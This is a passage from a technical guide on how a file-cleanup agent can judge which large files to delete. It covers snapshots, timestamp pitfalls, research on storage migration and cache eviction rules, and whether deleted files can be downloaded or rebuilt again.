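Clones have no equally simple check. The Mac's file system can show whether a file has ever been cloned, but finding out which blocks it still shares is slow and complicated, so the Finder doesn't do it. On copy-on-write file systems, the du command also typically counts shared blocks as if each file had its own.

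The remaining test is to compare the disk's free space before and after a deletion, waiting for the figure to update. *Curious case of maintaining sufficient free space with zfs*, from taras-glek-net.pages.dev, describes an automatic cleanup program on ZFS, a file system with snapshots and compression. Free-space figures took 5 to 10 seconds to settle after each deletion, so a program that checked immediately could delete more than it needed to. Adding up the sizes of the deleted files was also unreliable, because compression, shared data and snapshots can all reduce the space freed.

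Comparing free space also shows how much a deletion frees only after the file is gone, so it is best to test it first on a file that nobody will miss. On the example disk, an agent could delete the 6 GB installer, if the owner can download it again, and wait a few minutes. If free space barely changes, the agent should look for snapshots before it considers deleting the virtual machine.

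## Do a file's dates show that nobody needs it?

A file's dates alone don't show that nobody needs it. An old date can show that nobody has changed a file for years, and sometimes that nobody has opened it, but people keep many files they neither change nor open. The dates can also be unreliable, because some systems don't record when programs read files, and a file copied yesterday can have a date from ten years ago.

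On the example disk, the virtual machine disk (A) has not changed in 14 months and the archive of an old laptop (D) is three years old, so an agent could easily assume both are abandoned. The database (C) changed today, but many of the caches in F may have too, and they are probably the safest things on the disk to delete.

### What the dates record

Icicle keeps three dates for every file, and many systems add a creation date. Red Hat's *Configuring atime Updates* defines the short names that Linux users often use for the first three.

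| Date | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Created | When this copy appeared on this disk | A new copy of an old file looks new |
| Modified (mtime) | When the contents last changed | A file that arrived yesterday can look years old |
| Accessed (atime) | When a program last read the file | The system may not record it, and any program can refresh it |
| Status changed (ctime) | When the contents or details such as the owner or permissions last changed | People mistake it for the creation date |

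Some file systems don't record creation or access times, according to Microsoft's *Setting and Getting the Timestamp of a File*. FAT, an old format still found on memory cards and USB sticks, records the date of the last access but not the time.

### Old dates on new files

Suppose the owner of the example disk unpacked a zip file of 2016 photos yesterday. Unpacking normally preserves the modified dates, so the photos look ten years old, and a rule that deletes anything unmodified for five years would remove them today. Copying a file in Windows also keeps its modified date but gives the copy a new creation date, so the copy appears to have been modified before it was created. This is common, as most files in the Microsoft survey by Agrawal and colleagues had not been modified since they were copied to the disk.

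An agent can often spot a recently arrived file by comparing two of its dates. On Linux, an unpacking program can set the modified date back to 2016, but the system sets the ctime itself. A file with a modified date of 2016 and a ctime of yesterday probably arrived yesterday, although someone may only have changed its permissions then. On Windows, the agent can use the creation date in a similar way.

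Dates can also make old files look new. The standard Linux copy command gives a copy the current date unless the user asks it to keep the original one, and downloading a project with Git gives every file in it the date of the download.

Modified dates can also be out of date. According to Microsoft's *File Times*, Windows doesn't fully update a file's modified date until every program writing to it has closed it. A program can also change a file through memory mapping, which lets the program treat the file as part of the computer's memory. The date may then stay the same even after the program has finished writing, according to Microsoft's *Memory mapped file io may or may not update the file modified* (2010). Some databases use memory mapping, and a running virtual machine keeps its disk file open, so both problems are especially likely to affect large container files. Before relying on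 the date of A or C, an agent should check whether any program has the file open.

### When Linux records that someone read a file

A system that records every read has to write to the disk each time a program reads a file, which slows it down. Linux therefore uses a compromise called relatime, the default since version 2.6.30 came out in 2009. The kernel code, quoted in a bug report to Red Hat, shows the exact rule. When a program reads a file, Linux updates the access time only if at least one of these is true:

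- the file's contents have changed since the recorded access time (mtime ≥ atime)
- its status has changed since then (ctime ≥ atime)
- the recorded access time is at least 24 hours old.

This is coarse but accurate enough for a cleanup. Linux skips an update only when the recorded time is less than 24 hours old, so the recorded time is never more than a day behind the last read. If a file was read at 9:00 and again at 17:00 on a Monday and never afterwards, the recorded time will be eight hours too early. That error doesn't matter when checking whether anyone has read the file in six months.

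Linux doesn't record reads at all on a disk with the noatime option, so a file that somebody opens every morning could show an access time from years ago. Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization* notes that some programs fail without access times, but many administrators use noatime for speed. The command `findmnt -T` followed by a file's path shows which option applies to the disk that holds the file. It shows only the current setting, so if someone switched noatime off last month, the earlier reads are still missing.

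### When Windows records it

Windows may update a file's access time up to an hour late, which is harmless here, or may not update it at all. Microsoft (2006) announced that Windows Vista would stop updating access times to improve performance, and gave a command for turning the updates back on.

Windows 10 can turn the recording of access times on or off each time it starts. According to *How to Enable or Disable NTFS Last Access Time Stamp Updates*, an unofficial guide on the Ten Forums website, it records them if the system drive is 128 GB or smaller and stops if the drive is larger, unless the user has chosen a setting. The files on the example disk occupy about 237 GB, so if it were the system drive of a Windows 10 computer, access times would be off by default, and the agent couldn't learn from them that the owner used the AI model weights (E) two months ago.

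The command `fsutil behavior query disablelastaccess` shows the current setting. An agent that hasn't checked it should treat a file's last use as unknown, even if the access date looks old.

### Programs that make files look used

Access dates can also be too recent. A 2011 Microsoft developer blog post explains that "access" in the file system means that some program opened the file and read or wrote it, while users tend to mean that a person did. The post describes the resulting bug reports, in which a document that nobody has touched for months shows today's date because Windows did something that seemed harmless.

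Search indexers, virus scanners and backup programs can all have this effect. Many backup programs skip the contents of a file if its size and modified date haven't changed. But a program that reads every file once a week will keep every access date on the disk less than about a week old, even under relatime.

An agent can erase the evidence in the same way. Listing the sizes and dates of files doesn't change their access times, but opening the files can. An agent that reads every large file to look for duplicates can make them all appear to have been used that day. Even listing could change access times on older systems such as Windows 2000, which by default updated the access time of every folder found when listing folders, according to Microsoft's documentation.

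The remedy is to save all the dates before opening any files. Windows also lets programs read a file without updating its access time, and Linux offers a similar option to the file's owner.

A date that is too recent does less harm than one that is too old. If a virus scanner updates the date of an unwanted film, the agent may keep the film. If noatime leaves an old date on a database that somebody uses every day, the agent may delete the database.

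### Three reasons for an old date

Now suppose every date is correct. A file that nobody has changed for years could be:

- **Abandoned.** The owner forgot about a half-finished project or a downloaded film and won't want it again.
- **Finished.** The family video (B) has had no changes since 2019 because there is nothing left to change.
- **Kept for a rare event.** Tax records matter if there is an audit, and a backup matters if the original is lost.

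A file's modified date doesn't show whether the file is finished, abandoned or kept for a rare event. The access date can sometimes distinguish a finished file from an abandoned one, since someone may still watch a finished video. It is much less useful for a file kept for a rare event, because nobody opens that file until the event happens.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose somebody needs a file *r* times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that *t* years go by without anyone needing it is

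e^(−*rt*).

A file needed about once a month (*r* = 12) has about a 0.25% chance of going six months without use, so if it has gone unread that long, the owner has almost certainly stopped using it. A backup needed once every ten years (*r* = 0.1) has a 74% chance of going three years without use.

Item D could be a backup like that. If the agent first thinks D is equally likely to be abandoned or to be a backup needed once in ten years, three years without use raises the probability that it is abandoned from 50% to only 57%. The rates are invented, and real needs don't arrive at random (tax audits have deadlines, for example). Still, old dates are good evidence about files people use often but poor evidence about files they keep just in case, which include many large archives and backups.

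A file can have a recent date even if nobody would miss its contents. A program may rewrite a cache every day, and a log full of the same error message changes every few seconds. The recent date does show that something is using the file, so deleting it may interrupt a running program.

### What owners want done with their old files

People do want to delete many of their old files. *Retrospective Security and Privacy*, a university lecture by Ur and Mondal (2018), describes a survey in which Ur and other researchers showed 100 people ten files each from their own Dropbox or Google Drive accounts. The participants had forgotten that half of the files were there. Of the participants, 83% wanted to delete at least one file, and 48% wanted to delete or encrypt at least half.

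People deleted files mainly because they didn't expect to use them again. Chris Kanich, who worked on the survey, told the University of Illinois Chicago's *Clearing the Cloud* that he had expected to find "digital packrats" who would delete nothing. He had also expected privacy to be the main motive, but most people thought that unneeded files were taking up space. They were judging what they would need in future, which a file's dates can't show because they only record the past.

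A later study tested directly whether dates can predict those judgments. After 17 interviews, Khan, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage*, surveyed 108 people about 25 or 50 files each from their own cloud accounts, 3,525 files in total. For each file, participants said whether it was worth keeping, whether it would be harmful for someone else to see it, and whether they wanted to keep it, delete it or protect it with extra security.

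The team used the second group's answers to train a program called Aletheia. Its inputs were each file's size, type, last modified date and sharing settings, along with the words in documents, the objects in images, and personal details such as bank account numbers. For comparison, the team ranked the files by modified date alone, with the oldest as the least useful, and by a score that combined the date with how useful people generally found files of that type.

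They scored each ranking by how well it placed the files people didn't consider worth keeping above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of files not worth keeping, which was 38% overall.

| | Best simple ranking using dates | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.65 (date and file type) | 0.82 |
| Images | 0.35 (date alone) | 0.71 |

So sorting images by date was about as good as sorting them at random. This fits the idea of a finished file, because a photo doesn't become less precious as it gets older. In the interviews, people said files with sentimental value would probably stay useful forever, while documents for work or school often stopped being useful when the project ended.

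File size, however, was the most important easily interpreted feature for predicting whether an image was worth keeping. The paper doesn't report whether people preferred larger or smaller images, and few images are close in size to the files on the example disk, so the result doesn't settle whether large files are more valuable.

Aletheia predicted what people wanted done with a file 79% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "keep". When files are being deleted, its mistakes matter more than its overall accuracy. It marked for deletion 9% of the files that people wanted to keep and 7% of those they wanted to protect. Given the number of files in each group, these rates mean that about one in seven of the files it marked for deletion were files the owner wanted. Khan and colleagues recommend that programs like this ask the owner before deleting anything.

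The owners weren't completely consistent either. When 16 of them looked again eight months later at 136 files they had wanted to delete, they wanted to keep or protect 14% of them. Some people realised that a file might be useful, and others found that an old photo brought back good memories. Only one person had deleted any of the files in the meantime, so a file can sit untouched for months after its owner has decided it is junk.

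These results come from documents and images in cloud accounts, and the team chose the second group's files because they looked sensitive. Nobody has shown that the same figures apply to virtual machines, databases or long videos. But in these tests, a program given each file's date, size and much of its content still made mistakes that a careful owner would want to catch.

An owner's decision about one file may be a better guide to similar files than their dates are. Brackenbury, Harrison and Chard (2021) found that people often wanted to keep or delete similar files together, even when the files were far apart in their folders. If the owner of the example disk says that B must stay, the agent has some evidence that the other family videos on the disk should stay too.

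### Where date rules work

The best case for deleting files by date comes from supercomputing centres. *Building a Shared Resource HPC Center Across University Schools and Institutes* (MacLachlan, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes George Washington University's cluster, which has separate storage for different stages of a project. The university backs up the primary storage, where researchers keep input data and results, and has a long-term archive. It doesn't back up the scratch disk, because that disk only holds data for running jobs.

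Some centres also automatically delete files from scratch disks once they have gone unused for a set time, which was ten days at the centre Walker studied. That limit would be terrible on a home computer, but it makes sense on a scratch disk because the rule is published, which gives researchers a reason to copy their results somewhere safe before the deadline. If a file has gone unused for ten days, its owner has probably finished with it or saved another copy. In terms of the earlier model, the rule removes most of the files that people are keeping for a rare event, so the old files that remain are mostly abandoned.

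The owner of a personal disk has no such deadline. The family video has stayed where it was since 2019 because the owner had no reason to move it.

Even a published rule can use the wrong date. The University of San Francisco's *Data Cleanup Advisory* (2024) tells users of one of its servers that a yearly cleanup deletes files and folders that haven't been updated in the past year. But the program checks only the date of each user's top-level folder, which changes only when someone adds a file or folder directly inside it. A student who worked every day in a subfolder called "thesis" could lose everything. The notice warns users about this, and one way to prevent it is to add a new file to the top-level folder before the cleanup.

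Other institutions treat disuse as a reason to move data instead of deleting it. Harvard Medical School's *Research Data Storage Optimization* tells researchers to move inactive data to cheaper storage if they must keep it, and to ask the data's owner before deleting shared files.

There is also a privacy argument for deleting unused data, but it gives an agent little reason to delete files from a disk that the user owns and still uses. Tech Policy Press' *A Case Against Forever* argues that online platforms should delete personal data after a period of inactivity, because keeping it mostly benefits the companies and rarely the users. It would allow exceptions, such as for people who pay for storage. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns forgotten accounts on someone else's servers.

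An agent can still use a deadline, as scratch-disk rules do, by asking the owner to set it. In *If I press delete, it's gone*, Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018) studied how people understand the deletion of online data. They found that one expiry period for everything didn't seem to work, and that people preferred periods they could control. The owner of the example disk might agree to delete D in three months unless they find something in it that they need. If they look through the archive before then and find nothing they need, the agent will have a much better reason to delete it than its three-year-old date.

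## Why do storage systems combine size with age, and does their rule suit deletion?

Storage systems combine size with age because a file's size shows how much space removing it will free, and its age roughly indicates how soon someone will want it again. This works well for moving files to slower storage or clearing copies out of a cache, where a wrong choice means someone has to wait for the file. It suits deletion only when someone can recover the deleted file just as easily.

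### Moving idle files to tape

Computing centres had more data than disk space long before home users did. They used file migration, in which a program moves idle files from disk to slower, cheaper storage, usually magnetic tape, and brings them back when someone requests them. The system in *Case Study: Design and Performance Evaluation of a Permanent File Archiving System* leaves each file's entry in its folder, along with the tape's number. When a user opens the file, the system starts a job to fetch it.

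A request for a file that is no longer on the disk is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of requests that miss. Gibson and Miller (1999), in *An Improved Long-Term File-Usage Prediction Algorithm*, describe four common rules for keeping it low:

- **First in, first out** moves the files that have been on the disk longest, even if people use them every day.
- **Least recently used (LRU)** moves the files that have gone unused longest, whatever their size.
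- **Size only** moves the largest files, which is size-first ranking under another name.
- **The space-time product** multiplies each file's size by the time since its last use, and moves the files with the highest scores.

Smith (1981), in *Long term file migration*, tested migration rules on 13 months of records of file use. The space-time product gave acceptable results, though the best practical rules also used statistics on how long files usually go between uses. According to Miller and Katz (1993), in *An Analysis of File Migration in a Unix Supercomputing Environment*, the records came from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Among the rules that knew only a file's size and last use, the best one scored files by

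size × (time since last use)^1.4.

The exponent gives age a little more weight than size. Doubling a file's size doubles its score, while doubling its idle time multiplies the score by about 2.6. A 20 GB file idle for one month scores 20, and a 10 GB file idle for two months scores 26, so the smaller file moves first.

Although Smith's records covered only text-editor files at one laboratory, the exponent of 1.4 also worked best at two other sites. Stephen Strange found this on computers at Berkeley in 1992, and Gibson and Miller found it at a university in Maryland after trying exponents from 0.5 to 2.5. Values from about 1.2 to 1.6 did nearly as well.

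At Stanford, the rule could hold the miss rate to 1% with a disk big enough for only 1.5% of the data on tape. Miller and Katz report that at this miss rate, users would have lost a combined 6.26 minutes a day. Gibson and Miller give a disk requirement of 40–60% for the same miss rate, but they measure it against the original disk's capacity rather than the tape library.

In 1982, Lawrie and colleagues made a similar comparison on a quite different system at the University of Illinois. The space-time product again beat LRU, size alone and a rule that moved files as they became less active, but Miller and Katz call the margin slim.

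Smith and Strange both found size alone nearly as good as the space-time product, and in Gibson and Miller's simulations the two were indistinguishable on nearly every measure. These results support ranking by size when choosing files to migrate. They are weaker evidence about 50 GB files, because the typical file in Maryland was one or two kilobytes. Gibson and Miller also point out that a size-only rule will keep sending a large file to tape however often its owner uses it.

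Their own rule, file-aging, did better by accounting for past use. Each new file gets an initial value, which is higher for smaller files. The program adds that initial amount again each day someone uses the file and cuts the value by 10% each day nobody does. The files with the lowest values go to tape first. In their example, a 150 KB file used every day had a value of 0.132 after 11 days, while an identical file that nobody used had 0.004. The rule needed only 10–20% of the original disk capacity for a 1% miss rate.

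An agent cleaning up a personal disk usually can't do the same, because the file system records at most the date each file was last accessed.

### Why multiply size by age?

Olken (1983), in *HOPT*, derived the formula by treating disk space as something that files rent, so a larger file costs more to keep. Keeping a file on disk saves people from waiting for the tape, and the benefit depends on how likely a request is and how much a fetch costs.

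Let *h*(*t*) be the rate at which people request files that have been idle for time *t*, and let *c* be the cost of fetching the file from tape. If *h*(*t*) keeps falling as a file sits idle, the cheapest policy is to keep the file on disk for as long as

*h*(*t*) × *c* / *s*

is higher than the rent for one unit of space. When the disk is full, the files with the lowest values should go first.

If a 10 GB file has a 2% chance of being requested on any given day and takes five minutes to fetch, keeping it on disk saves 0.1 minutes a day on average, or 0.01 minutes per gigabyte. Keeping a 1 GB file with the same chance and fetching time saves 0.1 minutes per gigabyte, which makes it a ten times better use of disk space.

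The space-time product follows from this with two simplifications. The first is that every fetch costs the same, so *c* doesn't affect the order. The second is that the request rate falls in proportion to *t*^(−1.4). Under both, the files with the lowest values are those with the highest *s* × *t*^1.4. The second simplification is rough, because Smith found that the rate dropped sharply at first and became fairly flat after about 20 days. If it were completely flat from then on, a file idle for two years would be as likely to be requested tomorrow as one idle for two months, and only size and fetch cost would affect their ranking.

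Olken also allowed for the possibility that nobody will ever request a file again. Operators of large storage systems had told stories of users who treated the disk as an archive and kept dead files as backups. When some files are dead, a long idle time suggests that a file may be one of them, so age is still somewhat informative.

The first simplification, leaving out *c*, matters more for deletion. It is reasonable when every file comes back from the same tape library in a minute or so. On a personal disk, *c* might be ten minutes for an installer, while the family video (B) may be impossible to get back.

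### Web caches and the largest objects

The same problem came up on the web in the 1990s. A proxy cache is a computer between a group of users and the internet that keeps copies of pages they have requested. When it runs out of space, it has to evict, or remove, some of those copies.

Williams, Abrams and colleagues (1996) compared 36 eviction rules in *Removal Policies in Network Caches for World-Wide Web Documents*. They replayed five records of web requests from Virginia Tech's computer science department, each covering 37 to 185 days, through simulated caches with either 10% or 50% of the space needed to keep everything. They measured the share of requests served from the cache (the hit rate) and the share of requested bytes served from it (the weighted hit rate).

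Evicting the largest files first gave the highest hit rate in all five records. Most requests were for small files, and removing one 2 MB file makes room for a thousand files of 2 KB. Evicting the least recently used files first (LRU) did much worse, because many files went hours between requests and had been evicted before they were requested again.

The team also gives a small worked example of the rule's weakness. A full 42.5 KB cache must make room for a new 1.5 KB document. Size-first eviction removes a 15 KB document that users have requested three times, most recently one step earlier. LRU removes two documents, totalling 9.2 KB, that nobody has requested in a while.

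The evidence is less clear on whether size-first eviction also performs best when measured by bytes. Williams and colleagues reported that it did, and that even the smaller caches usually came within 10% of the best possible weighted hit rate in four of the five records. But *Proxy Caching That Estimates Page Load Delays* (Wooster and Abrams, 1997) cites the same study as evidence for evicting by size to reduce the load on web servers, but evicting the least frequently used objects to save bandwidth. Abrams worked on both papers, so the later account deserves some weight.

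A cache can serve a large share of requests but a small share of bytes. In one of the five records, audio made up under 3% of the requests but 88% of the bytes, largely because a student had built a popular site about a British recording artist. A cache holding everything except the audio could have served up to 97% of the requests but only 12% of the bytes.

*Hit Rate and Byte Hit Rate* (Cao and Irani, 1997) reported different results even for the number of requests served from the cache. Across four groups of records, LRU beat size-first eviction when the cache could hold 5% or less of the data, and did only slightly worse in larger caches. The paper also found that file size was unusually strongly related to how often people requested a file in the Virginia Tech records. Size-first eviction may therefore have done well in the earlier study partly because of what one department happened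 to be reading.

### Putting a price on getting it back

Cao and Irani's own rule, GreedyDual-Size, restores the cost that the space-time product leaves out. Each object in the cache gets the value

*L* + cost / size,

and the cache evicts the object with the lowest value. The cost can be whatever the operator wants to save, such as waiting time or network traffic.

*L* makes the rule account for age. It starts at zero, and each time the cache evicts an object, *L* rises to that object's value. The cache uses the current *L* to set an object's value when the object enters and again whenever someone requests it. Objects that nobody requests keep their old values, which gradually become low compared with those of objects added or requested more recently.

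Suppose a full cache holds these three objects, and *L* is 0:

| Object | Size | Time to fetch again | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate data | 20 GB | 500 minutes | 25 |
| Film | 5 GB | 50 minutes | 10 |
| Map | 1 GB | 20 minutes | 20 |

A new 5 GB object needs space. Size-first eviction would remove the climate data, which takes more than eight hours to fetch again. GreedyDual-Size removes the film because it has the lowest value, and *L* becomes 10.

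Say the new object takes 90 minutes to fetch, so it enters with a value of 10 + 90/5 = 28. Then somebody opens the map, and its value rises to 10 + 20/1 = 30. The climate data is still at 25, so it will be removed next. If someone uses it before the cache needs more space, its value will rise to 35.

A high cost keeps a large object in the cache longer, but not forever, because *L* keeps rising and eventually overtakes any object that nobody requests. This is sensible for a cache, where the climate data is still on a server. But a file with no other copy would need an infinite cost for the rule to keep it permanently.

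The results also depend on how the operator defines cost. Cao and Irani tested one version in which every object costs 1. With equal costs, the ranking depends mostly on size, and the climate data in the example above would be deleted first. This version had the best hit rate, reaching over 95% of the maximum with a cache 5% as large as the data, but it did worse when hits were measured in bytes.

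Another version set the cost at 2 + size/536, the estimated number of network packets needed to fetch a file. Dividing by size gives 2/size + 1/536. For large files, 2/size is close to zero, so a 1 MB file and a 100 MB file get nearly the same value, and their order depends on which one people used more recently. This version had the best results by bytes overall and the second-best hit rate. When the cost of losing a file grows in proportion to its size, there is little reason to remove the largest files first.

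### Rules that administrators write

Many large storage systems now let administrators write their own rules. Robinhood is a program for supercomputer storage that copies the details of every file into a database and then acts on the files that match a rule. Leibovici (2015), in *Taking back control of HPC file systems with Robinhood Policy Engine*, explains that a rule can combine a file's path, owner, size and last access time. One example is

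`(size > 1GB or owner == 'foo') and path == /my/fs/*.tar`

which matches archives in one folder if they are over 1 GB or belong to a user called foo. Size is only one condition here, and a large file in any other folder is safe from the rule.

Robinhood can also manage a disk backed by a slower archive. When space runs short, Robinhood removes the contents of unused files from the disk, and the storage system automatically retrieves them from the archive when someone needs them.

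Dynamo does a similar job for CMS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, whose data is on disks and tapes at sites around the world. Iiyama, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamo*, include a sample policy for clearing disks. It works like this:

1. Start when a site is more than 90% full, and stop when the planned deletions would bring it below 85%.
2. Delete any dataset that the experiment has marked as invalid.
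3. Protect any dataset that doesn't have a full copy on tape.
4. Allow the deletion of other datasets that have gone unused for roughly 200 days or more.
5. Protect everything else.
6. Among the datasets that it may delete, begin with the one that has gone unused longest. If two are equal, begin with the smaller.

Dynamo applies the first rule that matches a dataset. A valid dataset with no tape copy stays on disk even if it is enormous and nobody has opened it for years. Dynamo uses size only to break ties at the last step, and in the opposite direction from size-first ranking.

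Dynamo can therefore fail to free enough space. After one round of cleaning, in which it deleted 0.2 petabytes (200,000 GB), protected data still filled more than 90% of the capacity at some sites, and the policy left it in place. Similarly, an agent asked to free 50 GB could free only what it safely can and tell the user that this came to only 30 GB.

Authorised users can also lock data against deletion, and administrators can simulate a policy to see what it would remove. CMS uses these simulations to plan its yearly deletions of obsolete datasets from tape, where there may be no other copy.

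### A delay or a loss

The migration rules came from places that had to keep their data. Miller and Katz studied the National Center for Atmospheric Research, one of the computing centres they describe as having large amounts of data that can never be deleted. If its system sent the wrong file to tape, a scientist had to wait for it. The average wait for a file from storage was a little over a minute.

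In a cache, too, a mistake usually means fetching the file again. Bellavita, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Scientific Data Lifecycle in On-demand Distributed Storage Caches*, simulated a physics cache in California that uses LRU. With 40 TB, it served about 62% of file reads and fetched the rest over the network from the main collection. With 56 TB, it served about 89%. So the operators could make up for a mediocre eviction rule by buying more disks, but more disks would not recover a deleted original.

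The scores below apply the space-time product, a migration rule, to deletion on the example disk. They use the exponent of 1.4, count time in months, and assume that nobody has used an item since its listed date.

| Item | Size | Months idle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, family video | 48 GB | 84 | 23,700 |
| D, archive of an old laptop | 30 GB | 36 | 4,500 |
| A, virtual machine disk | 70 GB | 14 | 2,800 |
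| E, AI model weights | 26 GB | 2 | 69 |
| C, database | 35 GB | 0 | 0 |

To free 50 GB, the rule selects B and D. They are excellent files to move to an external drive, because nobody has touched either one for years and the owner can plug in the drive if they want to watch the video. But they may be the worst pair on the disk to delete. Ranking by size alone would at least have put B second.

The age part of the rule protects the database, which size alone would have ranked third for deletion. But the rule makes a finished recording the ideal candidate for deletion, and the score doesn't account for whether the owner could get it back.

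Researchers test these rules by their miss rate, which hides this problem. A miss rate counts requests, so a file that someone reads every day affects it about 3,650 times as much as a backup that someone needs once in ten years. A rule could send every such backup to tape and still have an excellent miss rate. The miss rate would be just as good if the rule deleted the backups instead, but they would be gone when someone needed them.

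Caches also log every miss, and an operator can use this record of mistakes to compare rules and adjust them, as Smith, and Gibson and Miller, did with the exponent. But the owner of a personal disk may not look for a deleted file for years, so an agent could use a bad rule on thousands of disks before anyone noticed the pattern.

### Using cache rules on a personal disk

These rules do suit the true caches on a personal disk, such as the 22 GB in F. If the agent needs only some of that space, it can reasonably start by clearing the least recently used parts, provided the dates are reliable. The developer with the huge Cursor cache did much the same by first deleting only the cache folders more than seven days old.

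Ranking files by the time needed to restore each gigabyte can improve on this. Suppose F consists of 12 GB of downloaded packages, which would take 20 minutes to download again, and 10 GB of compiled code, which would take five hours to rebuild. Restoring the packages would take less than two minutes per gigabyte, while restoring the compiled code would take 30. The packages should be deleted first, unless the owner is about to take a long flight without internet and needs them for work.

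The same reasoning applies to the AI model weights (E) and the installer (G), which are not caches, if the owner can download the same versions again. The main difference is that a program usually refills its cache automatically, while someone has to remember where E came from.

The rules don't apply to deleting A, B, C or D unless the owner has another copy, because no system will fetch these files back when someone looks for them.

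The space-time product is still a good way to choose which originals to move to an external drive, or which files to keep online only in a service such as OneDrive. The agent should copy the file, check that the copy is complete and readable, and only then remove the one on the full disk. After that, the external drive may hold the only copy of a family video. If that drive fills up too, the same ranking will put the video near the top again, and removing it then would destroy the original.

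## Can the file be fetched or made again, and is there another copy?

An agent can delete a file without lasting harm if someone can fetch or make it again, or if another good copy exists. Regenerability is how reliably and easily someone can download, rebuild or recompute a deleted file. Uniqueness is whether the file is the only surviving copy of its contents. The two need separate tests because a file can pass one and fail the other. The compiled code in F may exist on no other computer, but the programming tools can build it again. Nobody can film the family video (B) again, but the owner can safely delete this copy if a relative has an identical one.

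### From caches to recordings

Files fall into rough grades of regenerability, depending on what has to survive for someone to get them back:

| Grade | Example | What must still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Cache that rebuilds itself | Package cache in F | The program, the original data and usually a network connection |
| Download | Model weights (E), installer (G) | A working address, the exact version, any licence or login, and a network connection |
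| Build output | Compiled code in F | The source code, the build instructions, the tools, and the right versions of every component |
| Computed result | Output of an overnight simulation | The inputs, the program, its settings and the computing time |
| Recording or original work | Family video (B) | Another copy |

The grades run from easy to replace to impossible to replace, but individual files can be exceptions to this order. A huge download over a slow connection may take longer to replace than a program that compiles in two minutes.

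Linux has a standard folder for files of the easiest grade. The standard for */var/cache* requires programs to be able to regenerate or restore whatever they keep there, and to recover if someone deletes it by hand, which it says generally happens because the disk is short of space. AWS's */var (persistent variable system data)* explains that erasing the neighboring folder, `/var/lib`, causes data loss because system components keep their permanent data there, including PostgreSQL databases. If C were a PostgreSQL database, it would probably be in `/var/lib`. A list of folders by size would not show this difference between the two folders.

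The standard helps only with programs that follow it, so a folder called "cache" elsewhere on the disk is worth checking before you delete it.

### Checking a download before deleting it

An address in a file's hidden download note is a lead, and *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web* sets out how to test it. The test relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from all of a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The method in *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web* works like this:

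1. Start with the largest file and read the address that Windows recorded when the file arrived.
2. Request the file from that address. If that fails, open the web page that linked to it, if Windows recorded one, and look for the file there.
3. Compute the hash of the fetched file and compare it with the hash of the local one.
4. If they match, ask the user for permission to delete.
5. Replace the file with a small record of its address, name, folder, size and hash.
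6. Try the address again on a regular schedule, and warn the user if the file has disappeared.

Comparing hashes catches problems that checking the link alone would miss. The address might return a login page or a newer version of the program, or the owner might have changed the file since downloading it. If the owner of the example disk had spent a week training the model in E further on their own data and saved the result under the same name, the address would still work but return the original weights.

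A full disk may not have room for a second copy of a 26 GB file, but the agent can compute the hash as the data arrives without saving the file. On Linux, `curl -L` followed by the address and `| sha256sum` does this. At 100 megabits per second, E would take about 35 minutes. Some publishers list a file's hash next to the download link. Comparing against that hash is quicker but doesn't prove that the download works.

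Only about 1% of the nine Windows users' data was publicly available at its recorded address after 95 days, so if other users' data is similar, most large files will fail the test. A file that fails may still be replaceable, but the agent has no evidence that it can be replaced from that address.

A successful test download shows only that the file is available today. Bitnami had for years published free Docker images (templates for containers). *How to prepare for the Bitnami Changes coming soon* (Rueda Borrego, 2025) gave 29 September 2025 as the date when the company would delete its public catalogue. The old images would move to an archive that Bitnami described as temporary, and it strongly recommended that anyone who needed them make their own copies. An agent that tested a Bitnami address in July would have found nothing wrong. Bitnami also planned to withdraw ten images at a time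 for a day or two as a warning, so an agent that tested one of those images while it was withdrawn would have seen a temporary failure.

The source code stayed public, so someone who had lost a Bitnami image could still build it, but building an image is more work than downloading it and less certain to work.

### The same image on two machines

Whether a file can be fetched or made again also depends on where it is. HashiCorp warns about this in its advice on Terraform Enterprise, which companies run in Docker containers on their own servers to manage their computing infrastructure. When the disk fills up, people often try to free space with `docker system prune -a`, which deletes everything Docker classes as unused.

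According to HashiCorp, Docker treats an image as unused if no running container uses it, so the command also removes the images of stopped containers. Those containers may have stopped because of the fault the administrator is trying to fix.

On a server with internet access, Docker can download the deleted images again, which takes time. An air-gapped server has no internet connection, so unless the installation bundle is still on the machine, someone has to bring the images in from elsewhere while the service stays down. Recovery can differ in this way even if the deleted images are identical on both servers, with the same names, sizes and hashes.

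HashiCorp recommends checking all containers, including stopped ones, before pruning, and keeping a list of images never to remove. Running `docker image prune` without `-a` is safer because it deletes only "dangling" images, which are usually unnamed leftovers from earlier builds. On air-gapped machines, HashiCorp suggests exporting important images to a file with `docker save` before pruning. That file should go on another drive, or it will take up some of the space that pruning frees.

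### Having the recipe

Someone with a program's source code and build instructions may still be unable to build the same thing again. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested this on 2,000 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each had a Dockerfile, the recipe Docker follows to build an image, and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, so none was abandoned.

Only 1,123 of them, or 56%, produced an image. Some of the rest failed for other reasons, such as timeouts or inaccessible files. Solarin then built each working image twice with the same tools, and the two results were identical in only 30 cases. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 pairs match, but the other 884 still differed.

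How much this matters depends on what the owner needs. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, distinguish three levels of success in rebuilding an image: the new image is identical bit for bit, it contains the same software in the same versions, or the build merely finishes without an error. An owner who just wants to run the program again usually needs the same software in the same versions.

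By that standard, many of the mismatches are harmless. The differences Solarin found included log files and leftover caches. When Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers didn't match the published ones, and one of those differed in size by nine bytes. The layer containing the Go tools was identical. A hash comparison is therefore often too strict for a build, though it is the right test for a download.

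A more serious difference can arise when a recipe asks for a component without naming a version. The build installs whatever version is current that day, so rebuilding in two years could give a program that behaves differently or doesn't start. The 44% of projects that produced nothing are also a good reason to test the recipe before relying on it. An agent can build the program in a new folder or on another drive, check that it runs, and then delete the old output.

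### The price of an overnight job

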